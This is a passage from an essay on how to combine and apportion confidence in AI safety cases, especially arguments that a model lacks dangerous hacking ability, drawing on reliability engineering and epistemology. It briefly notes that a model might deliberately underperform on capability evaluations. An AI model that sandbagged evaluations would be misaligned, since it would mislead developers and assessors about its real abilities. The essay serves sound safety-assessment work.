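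Both groups could be misled by a model that deliberately underperformed, or could miss a prompting technique that nobody discovers until after release. The developer can write a separate side-claim that rules out such shared errors, require it in full, and use the diverse formula for what remains. If confidence in the side-claim is 98%, the two evaluations must together provide 96.9%. One evaluation alone would need that much, but two that are otherwise independent need only about 82.5% each. If confidence in the side-claim is 96%, they need 89.8% each, and below 95% no number of evaluations is enough.

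A repeat of the same tasks by an outside auditor, with the same prompts and tools, is closer to contained support. It may catch errors in running or scoring the tests, but it can't show that the tasks were unsuitable, so an assessor should credit it only for the errors it could have caught. An evaluation of a different ability doesn't count as a backup either. A low score in biology doesn't support a claim that a model can't hack, even if the two evaluation teams were fully independent.

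"The tests are valid" and "the model scored low" must both be true to establish inability, so each needs the stricter standard. They are not diverse support, because neither establishes inability by itself. A valid test may produce a high score, and a low score on an invalid test isn't evidence of inability.

A diagram in Bloomfield and Rushby's own report contains this mistake. It supports the claim that some software is correct with three subclaims: the specification is correct (99%), the software passed its tests (97%), and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, is correct (92%). The diagram averages these to 96%. If the oracle were certainly wrong, the average would still be 65%, even though passing the tests would then be very little evidence that the software is correct. Treating the three subclaims as a conjunction gives 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge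 that the average ignores how the subclaims depend on one another, and they then model the example with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of dependencies with a probability table for each item.

In the network, which uses invented probabilities, correct software has a 98.5% chance of passing the tests and incorrect software has a 33% chance. A pass therefore raises confidence that the software is correct from about 98.5% to only 99.5%. With the same pass rates, a pass would take an assessor who started at 50% to just 75%. Requiring evidence, before the tests begin, that the specification is testable cuts incorrect software's chance of passing to 13%, and the same assessor would then reach 88%.

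The equivalent number for an inability claim is the chance that a capable model would score low. Suppose the assessor starts at 50% and an incapable model always scores low. A low score then supports 95% confidence only if a capable model would score low no more than about once in 19 times. If the claim rests on low scores from two evaluations that err independently, each can miss a capable model up to about 23% of the time, so diverse support allows a lower standard for each evaluation. Stating the standard as an error rate is useful because evaluators can partly measure it, for example by testing models already known to have the ability.

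Inability arguments also have a source of diverse support that many other safety arguments lack. Many harms require several steps, and a model that can't help with one essential step can't bring about the whole. Suppose an attacker must find a flaw, exploit it and then move through the network undetected, and needs the model for all three steps. Showing that the model can't do any one of them is then enough to show that it can't enable the attack. If the three subclaims were independent, 63.2% confidence in each would meet a 95% target.

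The developer would need to show that every step is unavoidable and that the attacker can't get past it with another tool or a skilled accomplice. Showing that the steps are independent is harder, because a general improvement in the model may bring several abilities at once. For example, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network test required the newer model to manage every step of the attack. A developer could reasonably rest the argument mainly on the step that is hardest for the model and give the others little extra credit, unless there is evidence that the model fails at them for different reasons.

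## What the weakest subclaim does to the whole

People often say that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. For a conjunctive argument, this could mean that the weakest subclaim sets an upper limit on confidence in the whole, which is always true. It could mean that confidence in the whole equals confidence in that subclaim, which is usually false. Or it could be advice to bring every subclaim to about the same level of confidence, which is sound only under certain conditions. *Assurance 2.0* calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and bases the advice directly on that. But it also recommends multiplying confidences or adding doubts, so it does not equate confidence in the whole with confidence in the weakest subclaim.

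### The ceiling

Let W be the weakest subclaim. If W is true, then either all the other parts are true as well or at least one of them is false, so

P(W) = P(W and all the others are true) + P(W is true but another part is false).

The last term can't be negative, so the probability that every part is true can't exceed P(W). Bloomfield and Rushby give this as one of the Fréchet bounds, which hold however the claims depend on one another.

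If one subclaim is at 90%, the argument can't reach a 95% target even if the developer proves everything else beyond doubt. For example, if an assessor is only 90% confident that the testers elicited a model's best performance, more test tasks or better evidence about monitoring won't raise confidence in the argument above 90%. The developer needs better evidence about the elicitation itself.

Confidence in the whole argument also can't exceed the joint confidence in any group of its parts. In the seven-day example, the 60% confidence in the evidence about detection limits the whole to 60%. Combining that evidence with its side-claim lowers the limit to 48% if the two are independent.

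The probability of the weakest subclaim caps the probability that all the subclaims are true, which is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. An assessor with other grounds for believing the conclusion can be more confident in it than in the weakest subclaim, but those grounds then belong in the safety case as a separate line of support.

### When the minimum is the right answer

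Every subclaim can clear the ceiling while the argument falls far short. If seven subclaims each have 95% confidence, the minimum is 95%, which would meet a 95% target. The true figure depends on how far their doubts overlap:

| How the seven doubts relate | Confidence that all seven are true |
|---|---|
| No two subclaims are ever false together (sum of doubts) | 65% |
| Independent (product) | 69.8% |
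| Three of each subclaim's five points of doubt come from one shared cause | 83.8% |
| Four of the five points come from one shared cause | 89.2% |
| All seven are always true or false together (minimum) | 95% |

In the two middle rows, the shared cause, which could be poor elicitation, makes all seven subclaims false at once, and the rest of the doubt is independent. Even when this cause accounts for four-fifths of the doubt about each subclaim, the total doubt is more than twice what the minimum implies.

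The minimum is exact only when the last term in the equation for the ceiling is zero. This requires the truth of W, the weakest subclaim, to guarantee that all the others are true.

Confidence in an inability argument as a whole can come close to confidence in its weakest subclaim if the subclaims cover tasks of increasing difficulty. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a model can't do an apprentice's hacking tasks, 98% confident that it can't do a practitioner's, and 99.5% confident that it can't do an expert's. If failure at the apprentice's tasks guaranteed failure at the rest, confidence that all three subclaims hold would be 95%. But the subclaims about harder tasks would then be redundant, and the developer could delete them. Models' abilities are also too uneven for a strict guarantee. If there were a 1% chance that the model failed the apprentice's tasks but could do some of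 the harder ones, confidence that all three subclaims hold would fall to 94%.

Most of the subclaims in an inability argument don't imply one another. For example, the claim that a developer can withdraw a model within a day doesn't imply that the hacking tests were realistic, or vice versa.

### Pollock's defence of the minimum

The best-known defender of the minimum is John Pollock, a philosopher who also built OSCAR, a computer system for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, someone who sees an object that looks red may conclude that it is red, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that a red light is shining on it.

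Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, imagines an argument with 100 independent premises, each 99% probable. The probability that all of them are true is only 37%. If justification worked like probability, nobody could be justified in drawing a conclusion from all 100 premises together. Yet an engineer designing a bridge will use 100 independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock concludes that a valid deduction from justified beliefs gives a justified belief, however many premises it has. He therefore holds that the support for the conclusion can't fall below the support for the weakest premise, which he calls the weakest link principle.

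He then extends it to defeasible steps. If P is a good but fallible reason for Q, a reasoner can suppose P, infer Q, and conclude "if P, then Q" without relying on any premise. This conditional is as strong as the reason behind it. Every fallible step can be rewritten as such a conditional, which makes the rest of the argument deductive. The whole argument is then as strong as its weakest premise or reason.

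Pollock is stricter than most probabilists about separate arguments for the same conclusion. He doubts that their strengths add up, and gives the conclusion only the strength of the strongest argument. When two witnesses agree, he would ask how often such pairs are right, which depends on whether they tend to speak independently or repeat each other's made-up stories. His rules therefore leave out both the doubt that builds up across premises and the support that might build up across arguments.

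Lasonen-Aarnio (2009), in *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?*, notes the obvious objection to the weakest link principle, that risks can pile up when a deduction has many premises. The bridge example does not really count against this objection, because the engineer only needs the girder to be strong enough, and that rarely requires every measurement to be right. Suppose each of 100 measurements has a 1% chance of being outside its stated tolerance, and the design has enough margin to cope with five such errors. The chance that all 100 are within tolerance is 37%, but the chance that no more than five are outside it is 99.95%. The engineer is therefore right to trust the girder, even though at least one measurement is probably out of tolerance.

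A conjunctive argument fails if any one of its subclaims is false, but a single subclaim may have some margin for error. A model that scores far below a threshold on 200 tasks would probably still be below it even if the testers had marked a few tasks wrongly.

### The preface paradox

In the preface paradox, an author believes every sentence in a book but writes in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Both beliefs seem reasonable, although together they are inconsistent. If the book makes 1,000 independent statements and the author is 99.9% confident in each, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so the author should trust any given sentence and also expect an error somewhere. By the weakest link principle, however, "this book contains no errors" is as well supported as the weakest sentence in the book, so the author would have no reason to expect mistakes.

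An assessor who signs off a safety case is in much the same position as the author. If the case has 20 independent parts and the assessor is 97% confident in each, the chance that all of them are true is about 54%. The assessor can sincerely approve each part and should still expect a 46% chance that at least one is wrong.

Pollock's treatment of lotteries shows how a defender of the minimum might respond. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9999% likely to lose. Taking the minimum across all million predictions would support the false conclusion that no ticket wins. Pollock answers that the predictions defeat one another. If all the other tickets lose, this one must win, and by the weakest link principle the argument that it wins is as strong as the argument that it loses. So nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose.

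The same move would rule out too much in the preface paradox. An author who knew that the book contained an error would not be justified in believing any sentence in it, and an assessor who knew that most safety cases contain a mistake could not accept any subclaim. According to Lasonen-Aarnio, Pollock avoids this by relying on a difference between lotteries and prefaces. She argues that relying on this difference commits him to treating some kinds of lottery differently from others for no good reason.

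Lasonen-Aarnio also criticizes methods that calculate probabilities step by step through an argument. Confidence in each premise does not determine confidence in all of them together, since premises such as "it will snow" and "it will be freezing" tend to be true together. Multiplication can also give silly results. Someone who is 90% confident that it will rain, and infers that it will either rain or not rain, should be certain of the conclusion, but the calculation gives 90%.

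Both objections count against treating the result of such a calculation as exact, but not against treating it as a lower limit. For a statement that is certain, 90% is a correct, if unhelpful, lower limit. The philosopher Ernest Adams, who used "uncertainty" for what is here called doubt, proved that the uncertainty of any valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This follows because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the sum-of-doubts rule limits the chance of that.

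Adams's limit also deals with Pollock's worry that probability would make long arguments useless. With 100 premises at 99% each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing about the conclusion. At 99.99% each, they add up to 1%, so the conclusion is at least 99% probable. People can reason from many premises if each is certain enough, and apportionment is how they work out the certainty needed for a given number of premises.

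Pollock may still be right about when a person is justified in holding a belief, but his measure can't be used to meet a confidence target. The target comes from a formula for expected harm, which requires the probability of being wrong. Suppose any false subclaim would mean that a model is capable, and a capable model brings a 10% chance of harm. With seven subclaims at 95% confidence each, taking the minimum gives a risk of 0.5%, but the true risk could be as high as 3.5%.

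### Nineteen strong subclaims and one weak one

Averaging can hide a weak subclaim. If nineteen subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is 90.5%, which would pass a 90% target, even though confidence in the whole argument can be no higher than 5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case like this from two NASA researchers. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) extends another team's example from two hazards to 21. The other team's method scores how sufficient the evidence is for each hazard, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. Twenty of the hazards scored 0.80 or slightly more. The remaining one scored 0.05 because the engineers had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking proofs, so the proof did not show what they needed. This lowered the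 overall score only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument still passed.

The method also passed a version in which operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than the safety limit allowed. The overall score was 0.777.

Graydon and Holloway also merged nineteen of the sound hazards into one, leaving three, and reported that the score fell to 0.079. That figure is wrong because it divides the total for three hazards by 21 instead of 3. The correct average is 0.555, which would still pass their test. Regrouping the hazards does change the score, but less than they thought.

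Multiplying avoids the leniency, but Graydon and Holloway found a different problem with a method that works roughly that way. For a system with twenty hazards, the method gave "very low confidence" both when the assessor had high confidence or better about every hazard and when nineteen were certain and one had almost no support. They considered it implausible that the two cases should get the same result.

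Twenty independent subclaims at 86% confidence have about a 5% chance of all being true, the same as nineteen certain subclaims and one at 5%. The low figure may well be right in both cases, and neither argument is fit to rely on, but the first needs repairs to all twenty subclaims while the second needs only one. An assessor should therefore report the lowest confidence alongside the overall figure to help locate the problem.

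### Does a logical check solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the example does not undermine their own method, although it also uses averages for some arguments. Their method does a logical check before any calculation. Nobody would accept a subclaim with very low confidence at that stage, so the assessment would stop until someone fixed the case.

This is a good answer to the example as it stands. An assessor who writes down 5% for a subclaim has already noticed the problem, and should not need a formula to know that the argument has failed. (If nobody had noticed the wrong premises in the theorem prover, the hazard would have scored 0.80 like the others, and no method of combining scores would have helped.)

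The reply is weaker when the poor subclaim is merely doubtful. A yes-or-no judgement needs a confidence threshold for counting a subclaim as true, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't set one. Suppose assessors accept anything above 65%. Nineteen subclaims at 95% and one at 70% would all pass, and their average is 93.75%, but confidence that all twenty are true can't exceed 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the logical check can't pick out a subclaim that is true but less certain than the rest. They expect it to show up in the numbers, but it barely shows in an average of twenty figures.

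Requiring every subclaim to meet the confidence target would keep the weakest one from capping the whole argument below that target, but doubts could still add up across subclaims. Twenty subclaims at 95% confidence would each meet a 95% target, and their average would also be 95%. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. Without independence, it could be as low as zero, because twenty doubts of 5% add up to 100%.

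Adding up the doubts catches both problems. If the total is within the budget, each individual doubt must be too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the product and the sum as supplementary checks, because both are highly sensitive to weak subclaims and to large numbers of subclaims. But for a conjunctive argument, the sum should be the main test. The logical check is still necessary, because the total can't establish that the subclaims imply the conclusion.

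### When to aim for the same level everywhere

*Assurance 2.0* advises seeking "approximately the same high level of confidence in each claim" in a passage about unfinished safety cases. It suggests giving the claims deliberately exaggerated figures, such as 95% for high confidence, 5% for low and 1% for a gap in the reasoning, and then experimenting to see which have the most effect. The advice is right at that stage. A claim at 5% keeps confidence in the whole argument below 5%, so the developer should deal with it before improving the others.

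Once every subclaim is well above the target, the ceiling is no longer a reason to make them equal. The sum-of-doubts rule gives no reason to either, and the product rule gives only a slight one. For a fixed total doubt, the product is highest when the doubt is split equally, but splitting 5% equally among seven subclaims raises overall confidence by only about 0.1 percentage points compared with putting it all on one.

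The case for equal levels therefore depends on how much work the evidence takes and what an error would do. Suppose two subclaims each start with 16% doubt and are allowed 4% between them, and that halving the doubt about either always takes a month. Getting both down to 2% takes six months, while getting one to 1% and the other to 3% takes about 6.4. But if each halving took three months for the second subclaim, equal levels would take 12 months, and leaving that subclaim at 3% would take about 11.2. Even when both subclaims take the same work, the case for equal levels also requires each further reduction in doubt to be at least as hard as the last. If one experiment could settle a subclaim, the developer should run it and allow more doubt about the other.

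The consequences of an error must also be equal, at least where the decision depends on expected harm. Graydon and Holloway similarly argue that the equal weights in the examples they studied would be reasonable only if every hazard mattered equally to safety, which is rarely the case.

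## Where extra evidence is worth most

Suppose an inability argument has three independent subclaims, with confidences of 70%, 95% and 99%. Confidence that all three are true is

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.658.

A developer who can run one more study will probably use it on the 70% subclaim. That is usually the right choice, mainly because this subclaim has so much doubt left to remove. Each point of confidence gained there is worth only slightly more than a point gained on another subclaim.

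### Room to improve

The table shows what would happen if the developer made one subclaim certain and left the other two as they are.

| Subclaim | Confidence in the whole if this subclaim were certain | Gain | Gain per point of doubt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.94 points |
| 95% | 0.693 | 0.035 | 0.69 points |
| 99% | 0.665 | 0.007 | 0.67 points |

Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability theory, calls the gain in the third column the improvement potential. It is the product of two factors:

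improvement potential = Birnbaum importance × doubt.

Birnbaum importance, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the rate at which the reliability of the whole changes with the reliability of one part. For independent subclaims that must all be true, it is the product of the confidences in the other subclaims. For the 70% subclaim, that is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The last column of the table gives the value for all three subclaims.

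The improvement potential of the 70% subclaim is 42 times that of the 99% subclaim, mostly because its doubt is 30 times as large. Its importance is only 1.4 times as high. The importances also move closer together as an argument improves. With confidences of 98%, 99% and 99.5%, they all lie between 0.97 and 0.99. Under the sum-of-doubts rule they are always one, because removing a point of doubt from any subclaim takes one point off the total. The case for working on the weakest subclaim therefore depends on how much doubt it has left and how hard that doubt would be to remove.

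The gain from a subclaim can never exceed its remaining doubt, even if the subclaims are not independent. Confidence in the whole is P(A) × P(the others are true given A), where A is any one subclaim. If the developer learned that A was true, only the second factor would remain, so the gain would be

(1 − P(A)) × P(the others are true given A).

The second factor is at most one, so the gain is at most the doubt about A. If a subclaim is already at 99%, a hundred more test runs can add at most one percentage point to confidence in the whole argument.

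A subclaim with little room to improve still matters. Rausand describes another measure, risk achievement worth, which compares the chance of system failure when a part is known to have failed with the current chance. When every part is necessary, the measure is the same for all of them. The argument fails if either the 99% subclaim or the 70% one turns out to be false, so a developer who changes the model after release should recheck both.

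The advice also changes when either of two subclaims would be enough on its own. The importance of each then equals the doubt about the other. If two independent lines of evidence have confidences of 90% and 60%, the chance that both fail is 4%. Raising confidence in the stronger line by one percentage point lowers that chance by 0.4 points, while the same increase in the weaker line lowers it by only 0.1. Making either line certain would remove all four points.

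Rausand adds that no real component can reach 100% reliability, and suggests calculating the gain from the best level that engineers could realistically achieve. This can change which subclaim would add the most confidence to the whole argument. If the best available study could raise the 70% subclaim only to 72%, the whole argument would gain 1.9 points, while raising the 95% subclaim to 99% would add 2.8.

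### The minimum-effort algorithm

The minimum-effort algorithm in *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the Department of Defense handbook, is a method for deciding which parts of a series system to improve, and how far, when the system falls short of its reliability target. It assumes that raising reliability from one given level to another takes the same effort for every part.

The engineer lists the parts from least to most reliable, as R₁ to Rₙ. For each j from 1 to n, the engineer then calculates the level that the j weakest parts would all have to reach if the others stayed as they are:

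rⱼ = (R* / (Rⱼ₊₁ × … × Rₙ))^(1/j),

where R* is the target. The number of parts to improve is the largest j for which Rⱼ is below rⱼ. The engineer raises that many of the weakest parts to the same level, rⱼ, and does no work on the rest.

Take three subclaims at 90%, 95% and 99%, with a target of 95%. Their product is now about 84.6%.

| Number of subclaims raised | Level each would need | Present confidence of the best of them | Below the level needed? |
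|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.0% | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 98.0% | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | 98.3% | 99% | No |

The developer should raise the 90% and 95% subclaims to about 98.0% each and leave the 99% subclaim alone. The product is then 0.980 × 0.980 × 0.99, or 95%. Work on the weakest subclaim alone could not reach the target, because the other two multiply to only 94.05%, which is why the top row shows an impossible 101%.

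The same calculation is simpler in terms of doubt. The three subclaims start with 10, 5 and 1 points of doubt, and the total must fall to 5. Equal shares would allow each subclaim 1.67 points, but the 99% subclaim is already below that, and the developer can't recover the money already spent on it. It therefore keeps its one point, and the other two split the remaining four equally. The minimum-effort algorithm is thus equal apportionment with credit for work already done.

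According to the handbook, the result is a true minimum only if the assumptions hold, "which may not be possible". For an inability argument, the doubtful assumption is equal effort, since one subclaim may need a weekend of automated tests and another a six-month trial with volunteers. *Optimal Allocation of Effort to Improve System Reliability* (Dale and Winterbottom, 1986) gives an algorithm for systems of any fixed structure and treats a series system with identical effort functions as a special case.

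### When some doubts cost more to remove

At the cheapest split of a doubt budget, removing a little more doubt costs the same for every subclaim. Otherwise, the developer could save money by removing more doubt where it is cheap to do so and less where it is expensive. Each subclaim's share of the budget then depends on how quickly the cost rises as its doubt shrinks.

Suppose that getting the doubt about subclaim i down to dᵢ costs

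cᵢ × log(1/dᵢ).

Each halving of the doubt then costs the same amount. This is a reasonable model when the evidence comes from a series of independent checks, each of which would catch the same fraction of the errors that remain. The cost of removing a small further amount of doubt is proportional to cᵢ/dᵢ. Setting this equal for all subclaims makes each doubt proportional to its cost factor:

dᵢ = B × cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

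where B is the doubt budget. The present doubt about a subclaim doesn't affect its final share, unless it is already below that share.

Kettelle (1962), in *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment*, solved the same problem for machines. He also proved an inequality to justify minimizing the sum of the stages' failure probabilities, instead of the system's exact failure probability, when the system is reasonably reliable. Adding the stages' failure probabilities corresponds to adding the doubts about each subclaim in the sum-of-doubts rule.

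His main example has four stages, all of which must work, and each stage works if at least one of its components does. From the first stage to the last, each component costs 1.2, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.5 units and is available 80%, 70%, 75% and 85% of the time. The cheapest way to make the system available 99% of the time is to install five, five, four and three components in the respective stages. The stages are then unavailable about 0.03%, 0.24%, 0.39% and 0.34% of the time. The proportional formula, which ignores that components come in whole numbers, would give 0.10%, 0.26%, 0.33% and 0.32%. Either way, the stage with the cheapest components is allowed by far the least downtime.

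The cost can also rise faster, as

kᵢ / dᵢ,

so that halving the doubt doubles the total cost. Repeated trials of a procedure behave roughly like this. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about an emergency shutdown except that it has worked in every drill so far. By a standard formula, the chance that it fails next time is 1/(n + 2) after n successful drills. Getting the doubt down to 10% takes eight drills, 5% takes 18, and 2.5% takes 38. The cost of removing a little more doubt is now proportional to kᵢ/dᵢ², so the cheapest split makes each doubt proportional to the square root of its cost factor:

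dᵢ = B × √kᵢ / (√k₁ + √k₂ + … + √kₙ).

The table applies both formulas and an equal split to three subclaims with cost factors of 1, 4 and 9 and a budget of 5%. The last two rows compare each split with the lowest-cost split, measuring all costs from complete doubt.

| | Equal shares | In proportion to cost factor | In proportion to its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost factor 1 | 1.67% | 0.36% | 0.83% |
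| Cost factor 4 | 1.67% | 1.43% | 1.67% |
| Cost factor 9 | 1.67% | 3.21% | 2.50% |
| Extra cost if cost is c × log(1/d) | 7% | none | 1.5% |
| Extra cost if cost is k/d | 17% | 17% | none |

Equal shares cost at most 17% more than the best split, even when cost factors differ ninefold. A developer who doesn't know how cost rises could reasonably use the square-root split, which is close to the cheapest in both cases.

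This is reassuring, because nobody has good data on what confidence costs. Breipohl (1960), in *Determination of Required Component Reliability from System Reliability Requirements*, lacked good cost data for weapon components too. He assumed a cost of K₁ × e^(−K₂d)/d, which becomes k/d when K₂ is zero, and fitted the two constants to two cost estimates for each type of failure. He admitted that the data were sparse and that many other curves would fit them, but argued that without any curve, the choice between allocations would be arbitrary.

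In his example, three types of failure share a limit of 1%. Cutting the probability of each from 1% to 0.5% would cost an extra $90,000, $80,000 and $190,000. The cheapest split allows them about 0.31%, 0.24% and 0.45%, with the largest share going to the failure that costs most to prevent. (Breipohl prints 0.34% for the middle one, but that would take the total to 1.1%, and his own cost curves give 0.24%.)

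### When the weakest subclaim is not the best buy

Suppose the confidence target is 95% and an argument has two subclaims. The first is at 90% and needs a trial with volunteers, while the second is at 94% and needs only automated tests. Halving the doubt takes six months for the first and one month for the second.

Halving the doubt about the weaker subclaim would remove five points in six months, or 0.83 points a month. Halving the doubt about the stronger one would remove three points in one month. The next month of automated tests would remove another 1.5 points, and the month after that 0.75. The developer should therefore spend the first two months on the stronger subclaim and then start on the weaker one.

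The proportional formula divides the 5% doubt budget into 4.3% for the 90% subclaim and 0.7% for the 94% subclaim. Reaching those levels takes about 10.4 months of work. The minimum-effort algorithm would reduce the doubt in each subclaim to about 2.5%, which would take 13.3 months.

*Optimal Reliability Allocation*, by Malaiya, gives an example suggesting that a developer who works only on the weakest part may lose little compared with the best division of effort. A program has five blocks of code, and the testing time each needs rises with the logarithm of the improvement. The largest block also has the highest failure rate. The best division of testing time brings the program's failure rate down to 0.04 per unit of time, compared with 0.043 for spending it all on the worst block and 0.055 for dividing it equally. Testing only the worst block came close to the best result partly because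 that block made up more than half of the program.

A step-by-step rule can do better still. Spivey (1969) tested one in *Comparison of Reliability Allocation Optimization Methods*, using an invented system of 20 subsystems with random costs and reliabilities. At each step, the rule adds a spare component wherever it gives the largest gain in system reliability per unit of cost. The result was within 0.6% of the best possible. A developer could apply the same rule to evidence by repeatedly choosing the study it expects to remove the most doubt for its cost. The gain is less certain than with a spare component, though, because a study may show that the subclaim is false.

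### Evidence can lower confidence

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in a subclaim and is considering a study with a pass or fail result. If the subclaim is true, the study will pass about 97% of the time. If it is false, the study will still pass about 21% of the time. The overall chance of a pass is then

0.80 × 0.974 + 0.20 × 0.205 ≈ 0.82.

A pass would raise confidence to 0.779/0.82, or 95%. A fail would lower it to about 12%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

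0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.117 ≈ 0.80,

which is the confidence the assessor started with. This holds for every study and every claim, including the top-level claim. An assessor who expects a study to raise confidence on average has not yet taken account of something already known, and should raise the figure before the study starts.

The gains and costs calculated so far therefore apply only if the results are favourable. If a developer uses this study to try to raise confidence in a subclaim from 80% to 95%, there is an 18% chance that the results will nearly refute the subclaim instead. Engineers who improve a component don't face quite the same risk, because they can redesign a part that fails its test. A developer can also change the model, but must then assess the new one.

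A study that would probably pass even if the subclaim were false can't raise confidence much. Developers have an incentive to choose such studies because they rarely produce unfavorable results. A reviewer can guard against this by asking, before the study begins, how much a fail would lower the developer's confidence. If the answer is "hardly at all", a pass should raise confidence very little unless a fail is also quite likely.

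Some test plans aim for an accurate estimate instead of a favourable one. *Allocation of Test Effort for Minimum Variance of Reliability* (Maxim and Weed, 1977) divides tests among components to minimize the variance of the system reliability estimate, given the cost of each test. That aim suits an outside auditor, who has no stake in whether the estimate goes up or down.

### What a study is worth to a decision

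If the expected change in confidence is always zero, a study's value to a release decision comes instead from the chance that its result will change what the developer does. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) uses this idea to rank the uncertain inputs to a reliability calculation, and credits Felli and Hazen with bringing the approach into sensitivity analysis in work on medical decisions. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) points out the further advantage that the result is in money. An analyst can say that removing the uncertainty about one factor is worth €5,000 and compare that with the cost of removing it.

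Suppose releasing a model would gain $10 million if every subclaim is true and lose $90 million on average if any is false. Release is then worthwhile only if the developer is at least 90% confident that every subclaim is true, because 0.9 × $10 million equals 0.1 × $90 million. The developer is 80% confident in one subclaim and 97% confident that all the others are true. If that one subclaim is independent of the others, confidence that every subclaim is true is 77.6%, so the developer should not release the model.

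If the developer runs the study described above and it passes, confidence in the whole argument rises to 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.2%, and releasing the model has an expected value of about $2.15 million. If it fails, the developer withholds the model, as it would have done without the study. The study is therefore worth 0.82 × $2.15 million, or about $1.8 million, before subtracting its cost. A study that always revealed whether the subclaim was true would be worth $5.6 million.

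The table shows how the value of the same imperfect study depends on the starting confidence.

| Confidence in the subclaim before the study | Confidence in the whole | Decision without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | Don't release | None |
| 80% | 78% | Don't release | $1.8 million |
| 92.8% | 90% | Either | $5.0 million |
| 95% | 92% | Release | $3.4 million |
| 99% | 96% | Release | $0.5 million |

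If confidence in the subclaim starts at 60%, even a pass would raise confidence in the whole argument to only 85%, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the result. The study has no value for this decision, although it could raise confidence in the subclaim by 28 points. If confidence starts at 99%, a fail would still stop the release, but a fail is unlikely and would often be a false alarm.

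The study is worth most when confidence in the argument is right at the target. It is worth almost twice as much at 95%, where the argument already passes, as at 80%, where it does not. Developers tend to stop collecting evidence once they reach the target, but on these figures, one more serious attempt to refute the subclaim would be well worth its cost just after that point. If the developer would release anyway after a fail, the study is worth nothing to the decision.

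A study that is useless alone may be valuable when paired with another. Suppose an argument's only uncertain parts are two independent subclaims, both at 80%, and each has a study like the one above. Confidence in the whole argument rises from 64% to only 76% if one study passes, but to 90.25%, just above the target, if both pass. The developer should therefore assess the value of the two studies together, and can cancel the second if the first fails.

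Sometimes no affordable set of studies could raise confidence in the argument to the target, for example because confidence in one subclaim will stay below it and the whole argument can't be more certain than that subclaim. More evidence for the other subclaims then has no value for the release decision. The developer would do better to spend the money on safeguards, which lower the target, or on a different argument. The evidence could still help with a later decision, such as whether to use the same tests on the next model, but its value for that decision should then justify the cost.

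### Which defeaters to investigate first

Developers often start from a list of defeaters rather than a list of possible studies. Barrett and colleagues propose a method for ordering such a list. They follow a rule from *Assurance 2.0* that a claim counts as unsupported until the developer has dealt with every defeater against it. The order still matters, because finding out early that the argument fails saves work and lets the developer withdraw the model sooner if it is already in use.

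Their method has three steps. The developer starts with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system if they proved correct, since such changes could make work on the other defeaters pointless. The rest get a score:

score = (W_P × probability + W_I × impact) / (W_E × effort).

Probability is the chance that investigation will confirm the defeater. Impact is the rise in confidence in the top-level claim if investigation refutes the defeater. Effort is a judgement on a scale from 0 to 1, and the W's are weights the developer chooses.

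Barrett and colleagues try the score on their seven-day claim, in which their illustrative figures give a confidence of 0.17. One defeater is that novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks in the past. Refuting it would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 85%, and in the whole claim from 0.17 to 0.25. The other defeater is that staff might not follow the shutdown protocol when under pressure to keep the system online. Refuting that one would raise the whole to only 0.20. With all the weights set to one, the scores are:

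| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stay undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Staff don't follow the protocol | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developer should therefore investigate undetected attacks first. That defeater is more likely to be confirmed, has more impact and takes less effort, so any sensible rule would put it first, and the example doesn't test the formula.

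Adding probability to impact is hard to justify. The impact occurs only if investigation refutes the defeater, so a high probability of confirmation makes the impact less likely but raises the score. Probability is also much larger than impact, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, and they advise testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. They intended the weight on effort to let short-staffed teams favour easier investigations, but it divides every score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking.

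The score can put a trivial defeater ahead of a serious one. Suppose confidence in the whole is 50%, each of two defeaters takes an effort of 0.5, and the expected change in confidence from investigating either is zero. The trivial defeater has a 90% chance of being confirmed. Refuting it would raise confidence to 51%, and confirming it would lower confidence to only 49.9%. The serious defeater has a 20% chance of being confirmed. Refuting it would raise confidence to 60%, and confirming it would lower confidence to 10%. The trivial defeater scores 1.82 and the serious one 0.6, although investigating the trivial one would barely change confidence whatever the result.

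The same check exposes a problem in the figures for undetected attacks. If 60% confidence in the detection evidence already allows for a 75% chance that the defeater is correct, and refuting it would bring 85%, then confirming it must leave about 52%, because

0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.52 ≈ 0.60.

Someone who had confirmed that novel attacks stay hidden for weeks could hardly be 52% confident of detecting every one within a day. If confirmation would reduce confidence to zero, the starting figure could be no higher than 21%. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore what it was before anyone thought of the defeater. That depends on whether the starting figure already allowed for the defeater. If it did, refuting the defeater raises confidence. If it didn't, the assessor should lower the figure on discovering the defeater, and refuting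 it then brings the figure back to roughly where it was.

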